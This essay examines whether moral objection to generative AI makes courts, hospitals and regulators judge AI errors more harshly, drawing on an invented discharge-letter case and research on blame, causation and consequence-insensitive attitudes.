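# Does Moral Disapproval of AI Use Distort How Institutions Judge AI Errors?

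## Three judgements about an error, and what would count as distortion

Courts, hospitals, employers and regulators have to judge how serious mistakes were, who should answer for them, and what to change afterwards. Many mistakes now involve generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request. Some people think using such software for certain kinds of work is wrong, however well it performs. If that disapproval influences judgements about particular errors, an institution may treat an AI's mistake as worse than the same mistake by a person, and may misjudge which is safer. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested parts of this idea with survey experiments and with mock juries, in which volunteers decide an invented case.

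When a patient leaves hospital, the hospital sends the family doctor a discharge letter saying what happened and which drugs to continue. Suppose letters from two hospitals list the same blood-thinning drug at the same dose, which is twice the right one. Both family doctors prescribe what the letter says, and a week later both patients are back in hospital with identical bleeds. In hospital A, a doctor at the end of a long shift typed the wrong number. In hospital B, an AI system drafted the letter from the patient's notes and a doctor signed it without reading it.

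Both hospitals are invented, but hospital B is plausible. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian teaching hospital. The 56 who used generative AI for documents at least weekly, mostly for letters and discharge summaries, said they checked about 70% of drafts line by line, and 36 of them had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care if left uncorrected. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share of checked drafts may well be lower. In a pilot of AI-drafted clinic notes, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed nothing in 143 of the 960 notes with editing data, though they may still have read those notes carefully. Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found that an AI note-taking tool had swapped a prescribed drug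 for one with a similar name, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

### Gravity, blame and the reliability estimate

An inquiry into either letter has to settle how bad the error was (gravity), how much fault someone bears for it (blame), and how often the same source will err in future (the reliability estimate). People often conflate these judgements because one bad event prompts all three at once.

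The error is equally grave in both hospitals. The patient bled because the dose was double, and the bleed is no worse when the error came from software.

Blame is a separate judgement. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, trained their mock jurors on tests from American negligence law: whether a person failed to take due care, whether the harm would have happened without what that person did, and whether the harm was foreseeable. Both doctors were a cause of the bleed. But the doctor in hospital A made a slip while trying to do the job, and some of the fault may lie with whoever drew up the rota. The doctor in hospital B skipped the check that was the purpose of the signature, on a draft from a tool that its users should know makes mistakes. Many people would blame the second doctor more, and they could defend that without taking a view on whether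 AI belongs in medicine.

Blame does not determine the punishment either. A hospital might dismiss the doctor in B partly to get everybody else to start reading. *Mental states*, a review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), describes how the weight people give to an offender's state of mind varies between judgements of wrongness, blame and punishment, and between legal regimes, some of which impose liability without proof of a guilty mind.

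The reliability estimate is based on a count of errors. Suppose hospital B has checked 1,000 AI-drafted letters against the patients' notes and found a wrong dose in 20, a rate of 2.0%. The letter that caused the bleed makes it 21 in 1,001, or 2.1%. That rate is the same whether the doctor is mildly warned or fired, and whether the patient recovers or dies. An institution can therefore punish an error as heavily as it likes and still count it once. If hospital B had checked only ten letters and found no errors, the same error would raise the rate from 0 in 10 to 1 in 11, about 9%, and the hospital ought to be very unsure of that figure. One error can rightly count as more than one when investigators find a cause that is bound to recur, such as software that drops the decimal point from every dose below one milligram.

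An institution that only settles blame can miss an AI tool's errors. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a healthy London man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening. An AI tool named Annie had summarised a hospital document, apparently from his visit with tonsillitis, as a case of likely angina, and had added type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses to match. Matthew Noble, speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), attributed the mistake to a "one-off case of human error". He said a member of staff had spotted the mistakes, lost track, and saved the uncorrected version. That may be a fair account of blame, but the tool's summary was false no matter who saved it, and if the practice files the event only under human error, its records won't show the tool's mistake. Another NHS worker told Nolan that human errors of this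 kind are "fairly inevitable" when the summaries are so inaccurate. A hospital needs to know how often the drafts are wrong and, separately, how often wrong letters get past the person checking.

### What counts as distortion

A distortion is a difference in judgement that differences in the relevant facts do not explain. Which facts are relevant depends on the judgement being made.

| Judgement | Facts that may properly change it | Facts that should not |
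| --- | --- | --- |
| Gravity | Harm done or risked, number of people affected, whether anyone can undo it | Whether a person or a program made the error |
| Blame | Care taken, foreseeability, duty and ability to prevent the harm, any rule broken | Whether the judge dislikes AI |
| Reliability estimate | Errors found among cases checked, the kind of cause, changes to the tool since | How severe the punishment was, how much this one patient suffered |

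Someone who thinks it wrong to let software write to patients might object to the top row, saying that hospital B's error really is worse because it comes on top of an earlier wrong. But the earlier wrong, if it is one, is equally present in the 980 letters that gave the right dose. It is a reason to stop using the tool, and the objector can argue for that openly. Counting it towards the seriousness of one wrong dose makes the error look worse but adds no information about the dose. This reply is a substantive position, and a reader who rejects it will find fewer distortions in the evidence than one who accepts it.

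The definition also applies to leniency. If hospital B dismisses the missed bleed because everyone knows software has glitches, while hospital A disciplines its doctor for the same oversight, that is a distortion in the AI's favour.

Trusting one source less than another is often reasonable. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, a review, cites a 2004 audit that found errors in 30 of 605 drugs on handwritten discharge prescriptions (5.0%) and in 81 of 700 on computer-generated ones (11.6%). For dosing errors alone, the rates were 0.8% and 3.6%. Given these figures, a pharmacist would have been right to trust the computer-generated prescriptions less.

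The evidence on AI errors is mixed, so people can honestly disagree about it, but prejudice can also shape their judgement. Any comparison has to start from the error rate of people doing the same task without AI, which is not low. *Medication Discrepancies in Discharge Summaries and Associated Risk Factors* cites Australian, American and Canadian studies that found medication errors in roughly 10 to 40% of discharge documents, depending on what the researchers counted and how. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a test on 1,294 real hospital stays in which twelve doctors, without knowing whether a clinician or AI had written each summary, approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes and 70% of the clinicians' own. Yet *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), which compared summaries of 100 stays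 in San Francisco, found similar overall quality but more errors in the AI versions, mainly omissions. In a Dutch hospital, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found similar correctness across 292 pairs, but both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. These reviewers weren't told who had written each summary either, so dislike of AI cannot explain the gap unless they recognised the style. The Imperial team used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, so a hospital buying a system today would need new error counts. With evidence this mixed, a single bad letter is weak grounds for judging whether AI does the task worse than clinicians.

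### How a vignette experiment works

Comparing hospitals A and B is a poor test because they differ in two ways. In A, the doctor who signed the letter also wrote it. In B, AI drafted the letter and the doctor signed it without reading the draft or the source. If people judge B more harshly, the reason could be the use of AI or the careless signature. A fair test needs a hospital C, where a junior colleague drafted the letter and a senior doctor signed it unread. If people judge B more harshly than C, the careless signature can't explain the difference, because it happened in both.

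Comparing B with C is an identical-error comparison, in which people judge the same mistake after being told that a person, an AI or a person using AI made it. Researchers usually present the mistake in a vignette, a written scenario about a paragraph long, then ask for ratings. Participants are randomly assigned a version and typically read only one. The groups should then be alike on average in age, politics, opinions of AI and everything else, so that, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, differences between their answers reflect the difference in versions plus some random noise.

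Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American participants to imagine themselves as jurors in a case where a chemotherapy dose had harmed a cancer patient. The harm was always the same, but the researchers varied whether the hospital's AI had recommended the standard dose or an unusual one, and whether the doctor took the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made that decision. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, the doctor who accepted the advice got 5.45 and the doctor who rejected it got 4.74. When it had recommended the unusual dose, the ratings were about level, at 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting. The 248 German physicians in the study, who stood in for the experts that German courts appoint, also rated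 accepting standard advice above rejecting it. These results do not suggest a penalty for following AI advice. But every version of the case involved an AI, so the study cannot show whether people judge a harmful dose more harshly when AI was involved than when it was not.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the person's teammate was an AI than when the teammate was human. The direction of the effect varies across studies. Nguyen and colleagues cite one experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers had erred, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more.

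Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) pointed out in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that, even with random assignment, changing one detail of a scenario also changes what readers assume about the rest. People told that an imaginary country is a democracy form a different idea of where it is on the map. Similarly, people told that AI drafted the letter may suppose that the hospital was cutting costs, or that nobody had tested the system. Harsher ratings might then reflect a reasonable guess about how much care was taken, which is a relevant fact, rather than distortion. Studies can address this by stating the care taken in every version, and a vignette that leaves it out is weaker evidence of distortion.

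Researchers also cannot randomly assign moral convictions. They can randomise the label on the letter and then test whether the gap in judgements between versions is wider among people who object to AI. But those people may also doubt that AI works, and that doubt could explain their harsher judgements. Separating moral objection from doubt requires good measures of both.

How far any of this extends to institutions is harder still to say. A participant reads a paragraph alone and clicks a number, with no lawyer arguing back and nobody's job at stake, whereas a hospital panel has to consider rules, colleagues and a possible appeal. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 applications to real job vacancies in Germany and eight weeks later showed the same employers nearly identical profiles in a survey. They wanted to see whether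 the survey answers matched what the employers had done, and their subtitle calls the result a cautionary tale.

Real decisions also leave some judgements unrecorded. About a third of the mock jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues assigned some fault to the AI system itself, but an AI is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant, so an actual verdict could not record that blame. A single vignette, however well made, cannot measure the reliability estimate an institution builds up over hundreds of cases.

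### The four links

The claim that moral disapproval distorts institutional judgement is a chain of smaller claims:

1. Some people object to AI use on moral grounds. They think it wrong in itself for some purpose, which is different from doubting that it works well.
2. The objection makes them judge an identical error more harshly when AI was involved.
3. The harshness carries into what institutions decide, such as verdicts, sanctions and bans on a tool.
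4. Institutions then misjudge how reliable AI is.

Each of these judgements can be true without the others. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants did not oppose using AI, but that most of those who did said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. This is evidence that some people object to AI on moral grounds, but it doesn't show how they would judge a wrong dose. A member of hospital B's inquiry might detest the software and still grade the error by how serious the bleed was.

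Judging an AI error harshly does not prove that a person morally objects to AI use. Someone with no moral view could give the same ratings because of algorithm aversion, in which people who see an algorithm err reject it more readily than they would an equally accurate person. The disclosure penalty, the drop in ratings when people learn that AI had a part in the work, could have the same effect.

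Even if the panel feels harshly, a fixed scale of sanctions may leave it no room to act on the feeling, or an appeal may undo its decision. If it does dismiss the doctor and suspend the tool, the hospital's audit office can still check letters and arrive at 2.1%. A bad estimate can also arise without any disapproval. For example, a hospital that checks every AI draft but only one typed letter in fifty will find more errors in the AI drafts even if the typed letters contain just as many.

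The whole chain is much less certain than any one of its links. If each of the four links had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all four hold would be about 24%.

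## Moral objection to AI use and practical doubt about AI

Two members of hospital B's inquiry want the hospital to stop using AI for discharge letters. One thinks the drafts contain too many mistakes. Her colleague thinks a hospital owes every patient a letter written by a person, and he would think so even if the software never got a dose wrong. If a new audit found fewer errors in the AI drafts than in the doctors' own letters, it should ease her doubt but would not affect his moral objection.

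Both would give the same answer if a survey asked only whether they opposed AI letters. To tell such people apart, psychologists ask, "Would you still be against this if it proved safe and useful?" They call a "yes" consequence insensitivity and treat it as a sign of moral objection.

### The question's origins in research on food

In the 1990s the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied "protected values", moral rules that people refuse to trade against money or other benefits. Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, adapted Baron and Spranca's questions to genetically modified (GM) crops and animals. They asked 859 American adults to agree or disagree with four statements, including that they did not oppose genetic engineering and that it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". They classified opponents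 who agreed with the statement about prohibition as absolutists. After excluding 56 people who had contradicted themselves, they found that 64% of the remaining participants were opponents and that 71% of the opponents, or 46% of the remaining participants, were absolutists.

The other two statements measured further signs of a protected value. One was quantity insensitivity, the view that allowing a little of something is as wrong as allowing twice as much. The other was universalism, the view that something would be wrong even in a country where nobody thought so. Four in five participants answered these two statements the same way as the one about prohibition. Absolutists also felt more disgust at stories of people eating GM food, averaging 5.5 on a nine-point scale compared with 4.4 for other opponents.

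Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) surveyed 1,599 people in three countries for *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* and found still higher figures. Among opponents, 81% in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France were consequence-insensitive. In their 2019 slides, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, absolutists made up 53% of all American respondents, 73% of all German respondents and 85% of all French respondents.

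### The same test applied to AI

Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues asked these questions about AI in the working paper *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. Their co-author Yoel Inbar also worked on the GM food studies. They have revised the paper several times, and the newest version has four numbered studies, the second in two parts.

Study 1 measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used about as much moral language as those about GM food and vaccines, and slightly more than either. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Vaccines and GM food are useful comparisons because psychologists have studied moral opposition to them for years. The result is good evidence about press coverage, but it is weak evidence about how many readers think using AI is wrong, because editors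 write the headlines and the moral language in them may be about a faked video or a lawsuit.

Studies 2a, 2b and 3 examined this question in representative samples of Americans, for applications including AI-made art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed each application, and most opponents showed all three marks of a protected value. If "most" means at least half for every application, moral objectors by this measure make up 3 to 6% of the public for the least-opposed use and 22 to 44% for the most-opposed one. Scott et al. had put the share at 46% for GM food, slightly above the top of the second range.

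A minority of that size can still matter to an institution that decides in groups. If 5% of the public objects to some use of AI, a jury of twelve drawn at random has a 46% chance of including at least one objector. If 25% object, the chance is 97%. Lawyers can remove some of these people during jury selection if they ask potential jurors about their views on AI.

The researchers also used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that tests whether a few hidden variables can account for a pattern of correlated answers. A single variable explained attitudes to the different applications better than a separate attitude to each. The researchers interpret this variable as a general moral sentiment about AI, but distrust of the companies that sell AI would produce much the same pattern, since it would also affect attitudes to AI in art, law and companionship.

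In Study 4, the researchers invited back participants from two of the surveys, 75 and 573 days later, for a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. People who had scored one standard deviation above average on the earlier moralisation measure (higher than about five in six people, if scores follow a bell curve) used AI 42% less often than the average participant.

This is the paper's strongest evidence that people act on their survey answers. The old scores still predicted who would not use the tool, even though AI models improved greatly over those nineteen months. But participants who expected the AI to grade badly also had a practical reason not to use it, even if they were wrong. The 42% may therefore reflect both moral objection and practical doubt, unless the researchers accounted for how accurate each person thought the AI was.

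*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* has become more modest in its conclusions as the paper has grown. An early version, with two studies, reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of four applications (art, companionship and legal AI). It concluded that moral attitudes emerge first and shape later rationalisations. The fifth version, still with two studies, kept a form of that claim and added that most participants did not oppose using AI at all. The newest abstract calls resistance "partly moral" and leaves out the claim about what comes first. That omission is wise, because a survey taken at one moment can't show whether a person's feelings came before their reasons.

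### Which uses people reject, and for what qualities

A single score for AI in general hides large differences between uses. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, had 589 Americans judge 100 items, of which 80 were uses of AI and 20 were ways of treating an AI, such as thanking it. Each participant saw twelve items. For each one, they ticked any of five qualities that applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability) and then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7.

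The average ratings ran from 1.31, for letting an AI decide on launching nuclear bombs, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant. Letting an AI set criminal sentences without human review scored 1.85. Low ratings alone are little guide to the reasons behind them. Surgery by an AI robot with no doctor present scored 1.90 and a romantic relationship with an AI robot scored 1.89, but 96% of raters ticked "risky" for the surgery and 42% did for the relationship. For "unnatural", the figures were 63% and 97%.

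The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in the items' average acceptability ratings. Eriksson and colleagues got that figure by leaving out one item at a time, fitting a formula to the other 99, and using it to predict the missing item's average rating. Only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings came from which item a person was rating, and the rest came from differences between people and from noise. The formula can therefore predict that the public will dislike AI sentencing much more than AI scheduling, but it would do far worse at predicting what a particular juror or hospital manager thinks.

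With risk and benefit as the only predictors, the figure falls to 69.6%, so dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability add information that risk and benefit do not capture. Unnaturalness had the largest weight for uses by organisations, which include most uses that a court or hospital would consider. An item that everyone called unnatural would score about 2.6 points lower than an otherwise similar item that nobody called unnatural. The gap was 2.3 points for dishonesty, 1.6 for risk and 1.0 for reduced accountability.

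The qualities people attributed to a use of AI may partly reflect their attitudes toward it rather than cause them. Participants ticked the qualities and rated acceptability in the same sitting, so someone who disliked a use may have ticked every bad quality on the list. Eriksson and colleagues tested for this by computing each quality separately among people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, then averaging the two. The qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation in acceptability, about half the headline figure and a little under the 50% threshold the researchers had set for their main test. The two groups largely agreed about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement) but hardly agreed about which were beneficial (0.20). So people who reject a use of AI may also see less good in it, and moral objection and practical doubt can develop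 together in the same person.

People can call an AI use unacceptable without thinking it wrong in itself. For example, someone can reject AI control of nuclear weapons purely because of what might happen. Eriksson and colleagues did not ask whether favorable evidence would change people's views, so their study describes what people dislike about AI uses without separating moral objections from practical doubts. They found that people with more experience of AI accepted more of its uses, but the correlation was modest (0.22), and people who accept AI are also more likely to try it.

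### What people mean when they say nothing would change their view

The psychologist Edward Royzman has seriously criticized the idea of consequence insensitivity, focusing on the GM food research. If a woman who believes that GM food makes people ill is asked to assume that its benefits are great and its risks minor, she may be unable to imagine such food, or may suspect a trick, and so answer about the food she believes is in the shops. Her answer that it should be banned anyway would then express a practical worry, even though it sounds absolute.

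In *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, Royzman and colleagues ran five studies on people who had agreed with the prohibition statement. Most either did not understand the question or could not give a valid answer. When the researchers clarified the wording and screened out people who could not answer validly, absolutism fell to nearly zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most said they would welcome it.

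Some of the original data also support this. Scott et al. dropped 56 people, 6.5% of a sample that had already passed two attention checks, who had agreed both that they did not oppose genetic engineering and that it should be banned whatever its benefits. The study's participants also answered questions about fishing in a way that kills dolphins, and 72% of those with consistent answers were classed as absolutists. It is hard to believe that nearly three-quarters of Americans would forbid such fishing if it were the only way to save a village from famine. Many probably meant that they felt strongly about it.

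Researchers also disagree about the emotion behind the answers. Scott et al. tied absolutism to disgust, while Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, found that fear predicted it better, specifically a tendency to feel creeped out by strange events. Fear is closer than disgust to a worry about danger, though feeling creeped out is not really an assessment of risk.

The critics' method also has a weakness. People sometimes refuse to weigh two things against each other because they find the comparison itself repugnant, and *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of American and Canadian views on gene editing, proposes that some of the public sees the technology this way. A person with a real conviction may refuse to suppose, even hypothetically, that the technology is safe. If the screening removed people for refusing, it removed some of the absolutists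 it was meant to count.

Inbar and colleagues have since gathered more evidence for the measure. In their three-country study, consequence-insensitive opponents were more likely than other opponents to show quantity insensitivity and universalism. They also cared more about the issue, were less willing to eat GM food, and were more willing to campaign against it. These results show that the question identifies a distinct and more determined group, but they are weaker evidence about why its members are determined. People who are badly frightened of GM food would also refuse to eat it and campaign against it, and people who misread one abstract survey item may also misread the items on quantity insensitivity and universalism.

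Their 2019 slides report that opposition to GM food responds specifically to moral counter-arguments. If so, opponents who say "nothing would change my view" are right at most about evidence on safety. People who oppose GM food because they doubt it is safe should respond more to facts about safety than to moral arguments, so the result supports the view that at least some opponents object on moral grounds.

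The dispute over AI centres on a finding by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues that people who moralise AI typically justify themselves in practical language. Inzlicht believes that such people feel AI is wrong and then give whatever reason is available, first the water it uses, then its mistakes, then the value of doing the work oneself. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has long argued that moral judgement in general works this way, with quick intuitions first and reasons built afterwards to defend them. Royzman's work suggests instead that opponents give practical reasons because they have practical reasons, and that the survey question has mislabelled them as moral objectors. Asking opponents of AI the clarified version of the question would help considerably in deciding between these readings. Until someone does, the 22 to 44% for the most-opposed use is better read as an upper limit on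 moral objection, and the true share may be far lower.

The question can also miss people with moral objections, because its GM food version is about a ban. Someone may think it wrong to send an AI-written condolence letter without wanting the law to forbid it.

### Whether a fixed objection can be reasonable

Almost everyone holds some moral views that no benefit would change. Many people, for example, think buying and selling human organs is wrong even if a market would leave patients better off on average, and few would call them irrational for it. A moral objection to AI use that holds regardless of the consequences is likewise not mistaken for that reason alone.

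A fixed objection to AI use is strongest where the point of an act lies partly in who does it. For example, someone may believe that a defendant is entitled to be sentenced by a person who can be held accountable for the sentence. A program would not meet that demand even if it sentenced more consistently than any judge.

Inzlicht thinks people should moralise as little as they can, and that when they do, their moral views should respond to evidence. He grants that fixed rules have a place but says they have led people badly astray, as with the once-common belief that homosexuality is an abomination. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), he writes that she accepts that a fixed objection to AI could be reasonable and then asks whether it is, given what researchers know about AI and about how moralisation works. In *AI's Fiercest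 Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), she objects that critics leave discussions in which they might shape the rules, but she does not want them to give up their moral views.

*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* makes a more sceptical case. It argues that human minds evolved to see wrongdoing too readily, because missing a cheat harmed our ancestors more than accusing an honest partner did, and that emotionally charged AI issues trigger this tendency. That might explain why people moralise AI more than they should, but it cannot show which objections are mistaken, because the same tendency would also respond to real wrongs.

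The finding of a single underlying attitude may support the sceptics less than it first appears to, because some reasons for objecting to AI apply to every use. The belief that a defendant deserves a human judge is a reason to object to AI sentencing but not to AI-made pictures, so people who objected for that reason should answer differently about the two. But a person who thinks that companies built these systems by taking writers' and artists' work without permission has the same complaint about a chatbot, a legal tool and a picture generator. Benefits to users don't address that complaint, so she would truthfully report that her view would survive good news about safety and usefulness. Yet her view depends on a fact about how the systems were built, and she might drop it if a company paid for everything it trained on. Researchers who relied on the usual survey question would count her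 as immovable because it doesn't ask about that possibility.

None of these studies showed participants a mistake. The surveys measured attitudes and the grading task measured whether people used AI, so we can't tell from them whether disapproval makes an error look worse. An experiment to test this would need more than the standard question, because researchers who relied on it alone would probably count many doubters as objectors.

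## How disapproval of a choice can change judgement of its result

Moral objection to AI can make a wrong dose look worse only if disapproving of a choice makes people judge its result more harshly. Alicke (1992) tested this in *Culpable Causation* with a story about a car crash.

In the story, John drives home at about 40 miles an hour, 10 over the limit, and hits another car at an intersection, breaking the other driver's collarbone and arm. Half of the 174 students in the experiment read that John was hurrying to hide an anniversary present before his parents saw it, and the other half read that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine. John was named as the primary cause of the accident by 43 of the 87 students who read about the gift, compared with 69 of the 87 who read about the cocaine.

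Every version also mentioned another contributing factor: oil on the road, a branch hiding the stop sign, or another driver who ignored a stop sign. In the version with the other driver, 8 of 29 students named John when he had a present to hide, and 17 of 29 named him when he had cocaine to hide.

Asking for a single cause makes the effect look large, because a slight leaning is enough to change an answer. On scales from 0 to 10, John's rating as a cause rose only from 5.7 to 6.5, and his rating for responsibility from 6.1 to 7.0. The students also said how much money the injured driver should get, the closest the experiment came to an institutional decision, and Alicke reported no effect of motive on those amounts. The averages work out to about $20,600 and $22,900, and individual answers varied so much that chance could easily produce that gap. The students may also have reasoned that compensation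 pays for injuries, which were the same in both versions.

In another of Alicke's experiments, 382 students read about a man who poisoned his business partner, either on purpose or by carelessly reaching for the wrong jar. Versions of the coroner's report differed on whether the partner would have died anyway. Alicke scored how far students rated the poisoning above the other possible causes of death. The coroner's finding changed that score by 5.9 points, while the man's intent changed it by only 0.8. If hospital inquiries work the same way, disapproval should matter most where there is little evidence about what went wrong.

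### Culpable control

Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, built a general theory around such results. When people judge a harm, they ask, much as courts do, how much control someone had: whether he chose the act, whether the act caused the harm, and whether he wanted or foresaw it. But people also react quickly and emotionally to the event and those involved, sometimes because of things that are not evidence, such as a person's reputation or social group. A bad reaction leads them to exaggerate the person's control, accept weaker proof, or look for information that supports blaming him. Alicke calls this blame validation. He thinks people blame by default and often make too little allowance for excuses.

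Suppose a member of hospital B's inquiry finds AI-written letters repellent. On this theory, he will be quick to conclude that the doctor knew the draft was risky, and he will need less proof that reading it would have caught the wrong dose. He may also search old letters for other AI mistakes, and finding some would affect his view of both the tool and the doctor.

### The professor's pen

Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, found a similar pattern with a much more minor offence. In the study's scenario, a university receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Professors and administrative assistants both take them, though only the assistants are allowed to. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Most participants said that the professor had caused the problem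 and that the assistant had not, although each had taken one pen.

*Person as scientist, person as moralist* (2010), Knobe's review of this research, cites a follow-up in which the effect remained even though professors always took pens and assistants never did. This suggests that people don't pick out the professor just because his behaviour seems odd. The review also cites an experiment by Cushman and colleagues in which pro-life participants were more inclined than pro-choice ones to see a woman's decision to seek an abortion as a cause of what happened afterwards. That result is the closest precedent for the claim about AI, because the act was the same and the observers differed in their moral view of it.

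Knobe argues that these effects aren't a bias, because moral considerations are part of how people ordinarily understand causes and intentions. Some of his evidence comes from a story about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring that it will harm the environment. Most people say he harmed it intentionally. If the programme helps the environment instead, most say he helped it unintentionally. Patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion gave the same pattern of answers, so sudden anger can't be the whole explanation. Knobe accepts that people might calmly decide to blame someone and then look for a justification, which would still be a bias.

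### The argument applied to AI

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. An observer disapproves of using AI for some task.
2. Disapproval of an act raises its perceived causal role and the blame for its result.
3. So the same error looks worse to that observer when AI was involved.

Most of the evidence for the second premise concerns acts that nearly everyone disapproves of, such as hiding cocaine or breaking a known rule. The doctor in hospital B may have broken no rule by using the software, and may have used it to spend more time with patients. Only some observers would disapprove of her choice, so the abortion result is more relevant than the crash result.

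The conclusion also claims more than the premises support. Alicke and Knobe asked who caused a harm and who was responsible for it, not how bad it was. Nothing in their results suggests that the other driver's broken arm seemed worse when John had cocaine. The argument therefore gives much better support for the claim that disapproval distorts blame than for the claim that it distorts how serious a harm seems.

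An objector could accept that disapproval has this effect but deny that it is a distortion, arguing that someone who does wrong should answer for more of what follows. Negligence law generally holds people liable only for the kind of harm whose risk made their conduct careless. If AI letters are wrong because patients deserve a human author, a doubled dose is not that kind of harm. It would be if the letters are wrong because the software makes dosing mistakes, but that is a practical objection, which an audit can test.

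### Other explanations for the same results

The word "cause" may be misleading researchers. Schwenkler and Sievers, in *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, argue that people often use it to mean "is responsible for", especially when something has gone wrong. In their new version of the pen story, readers had to infer who had taken a pen, and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 7. Agreement that Professor Smith "caused the problem" averaged 5.32 when he was not allowed the pens and 3.70 when he was. Agreement that he "took a pen" was almost the same, at 5.82 and 5.97. The comparison isn't perfect, because only 71 of the 126 participants passed the comprehension check and taking a pen is a simpler event than causing a problem. But it suggests that whether the professor was allowed the pens affected how much readers held the act against him, and not what they thought he had done.

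If disapproval of a choice changes how people judge its result, an incident report that lists "AI draft" as the cause of a bleed may reflect the committee's opinion of AI as much as its view of what happened. A report stating that the draft gave the wrong dose and the doctor did not read it would leave less room for opinion.

Bertram Malle and colleagues, who developed the path model of blame, see people as more reasonable than Alicke does. They think people mostly adjust blame in response to relevant information. A man racing home to hide cocaine may be more frantic than one hiding a present, and he may have taken some of the drug. Alicke's story gave both drivers the same speed but did not mention how carefully either was watching the road, so his students could reasonably have guessed that they differed. Readers may make similar guesses about a hospital that uses AI.

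Replications have not settled the matter. Schwenkler and Sievers reproduced the basic effect of rule-breaking on how people use the word "caused", so that effect looks solid. The claim that a desire to blame produces the effect has less support from replications. FORRT's *Causation, Norm Violation, and Culpable Control*, an entry in a database of replications, covers a 2011 paper on this question by Alicke, David Rose and Dori Bloom. It lists one replication attempt, from 2018, which failed. The entry doesn't list which of the paper's effects the replicators tested, and one failure is not much evidence either way.

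### Moral views and beliefs about facts

Disapproval might also change what people think is true. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) proposed that people resolve moral conflicts by adjusting their beliefs about consequences until the act they think is right also seems to work best. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe the experiments in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. More than 1,500 people first said how wrong they thought the death penalty and three other policies were, regardless of their effects, and then answered factual questions, such as whether executions deter crime. The more immoral people thought a policy was, the fewer benefits and the more drawbacks they expected from it.

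That correlation could arise because people condemn policies that they think don't work. So Liu and Ditto gave participants an essay that argued for or against the death penalty on purely moral grounds, without discussing its costs or benefits. People who read that it was wrong in itself became more likely to think that it failed to prevent crime and that courts executed innocent people. The opposite essay moved beliefs the other way. *Moral Coherence Processes* doesn't report how large the shifts were, and participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. But *Motivated Political Reasoning* describes a later experiment on a representative sample of 1,500 Americans, which also found that moral values influenced factual beliefs, by way of people's existing political leanings. That experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan in advance.

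These results bear on the reliability estimate more directly than the crash or pen cases do. Someone who thinks AI letters are morally wrong in themselves may come to believe that they contain more mistakes, without having seen any. Some practical doubts about the letters would then come from moral objection. A published error count might correct the belief, though the death penalty experiments did not test that.

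### Regret about using AI

The most closely related experiment on AI measured regret. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis. Participants read whether their colleagues usually asked a senior analyst or an AI tool for help, and which of the two they themselves had asked. In every version the client was disappointed with the report, and participants rated their regret on a five-point scale.

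Regret was 0.89 points higher on average when people had used AI and 0.25 points higher when they had gone against the firm's habit. The two effects interacted. Where the habit was to ask the analyst, regret averaged 4.3 for using AI and 3.2 for asking the analyst. Where the habit was to use AI, the averages were 3.9 and 3.3. Regret was therefore fairly low after asking the analyst under either habit, and the firm's habit mattered mainly to people who had used AI.

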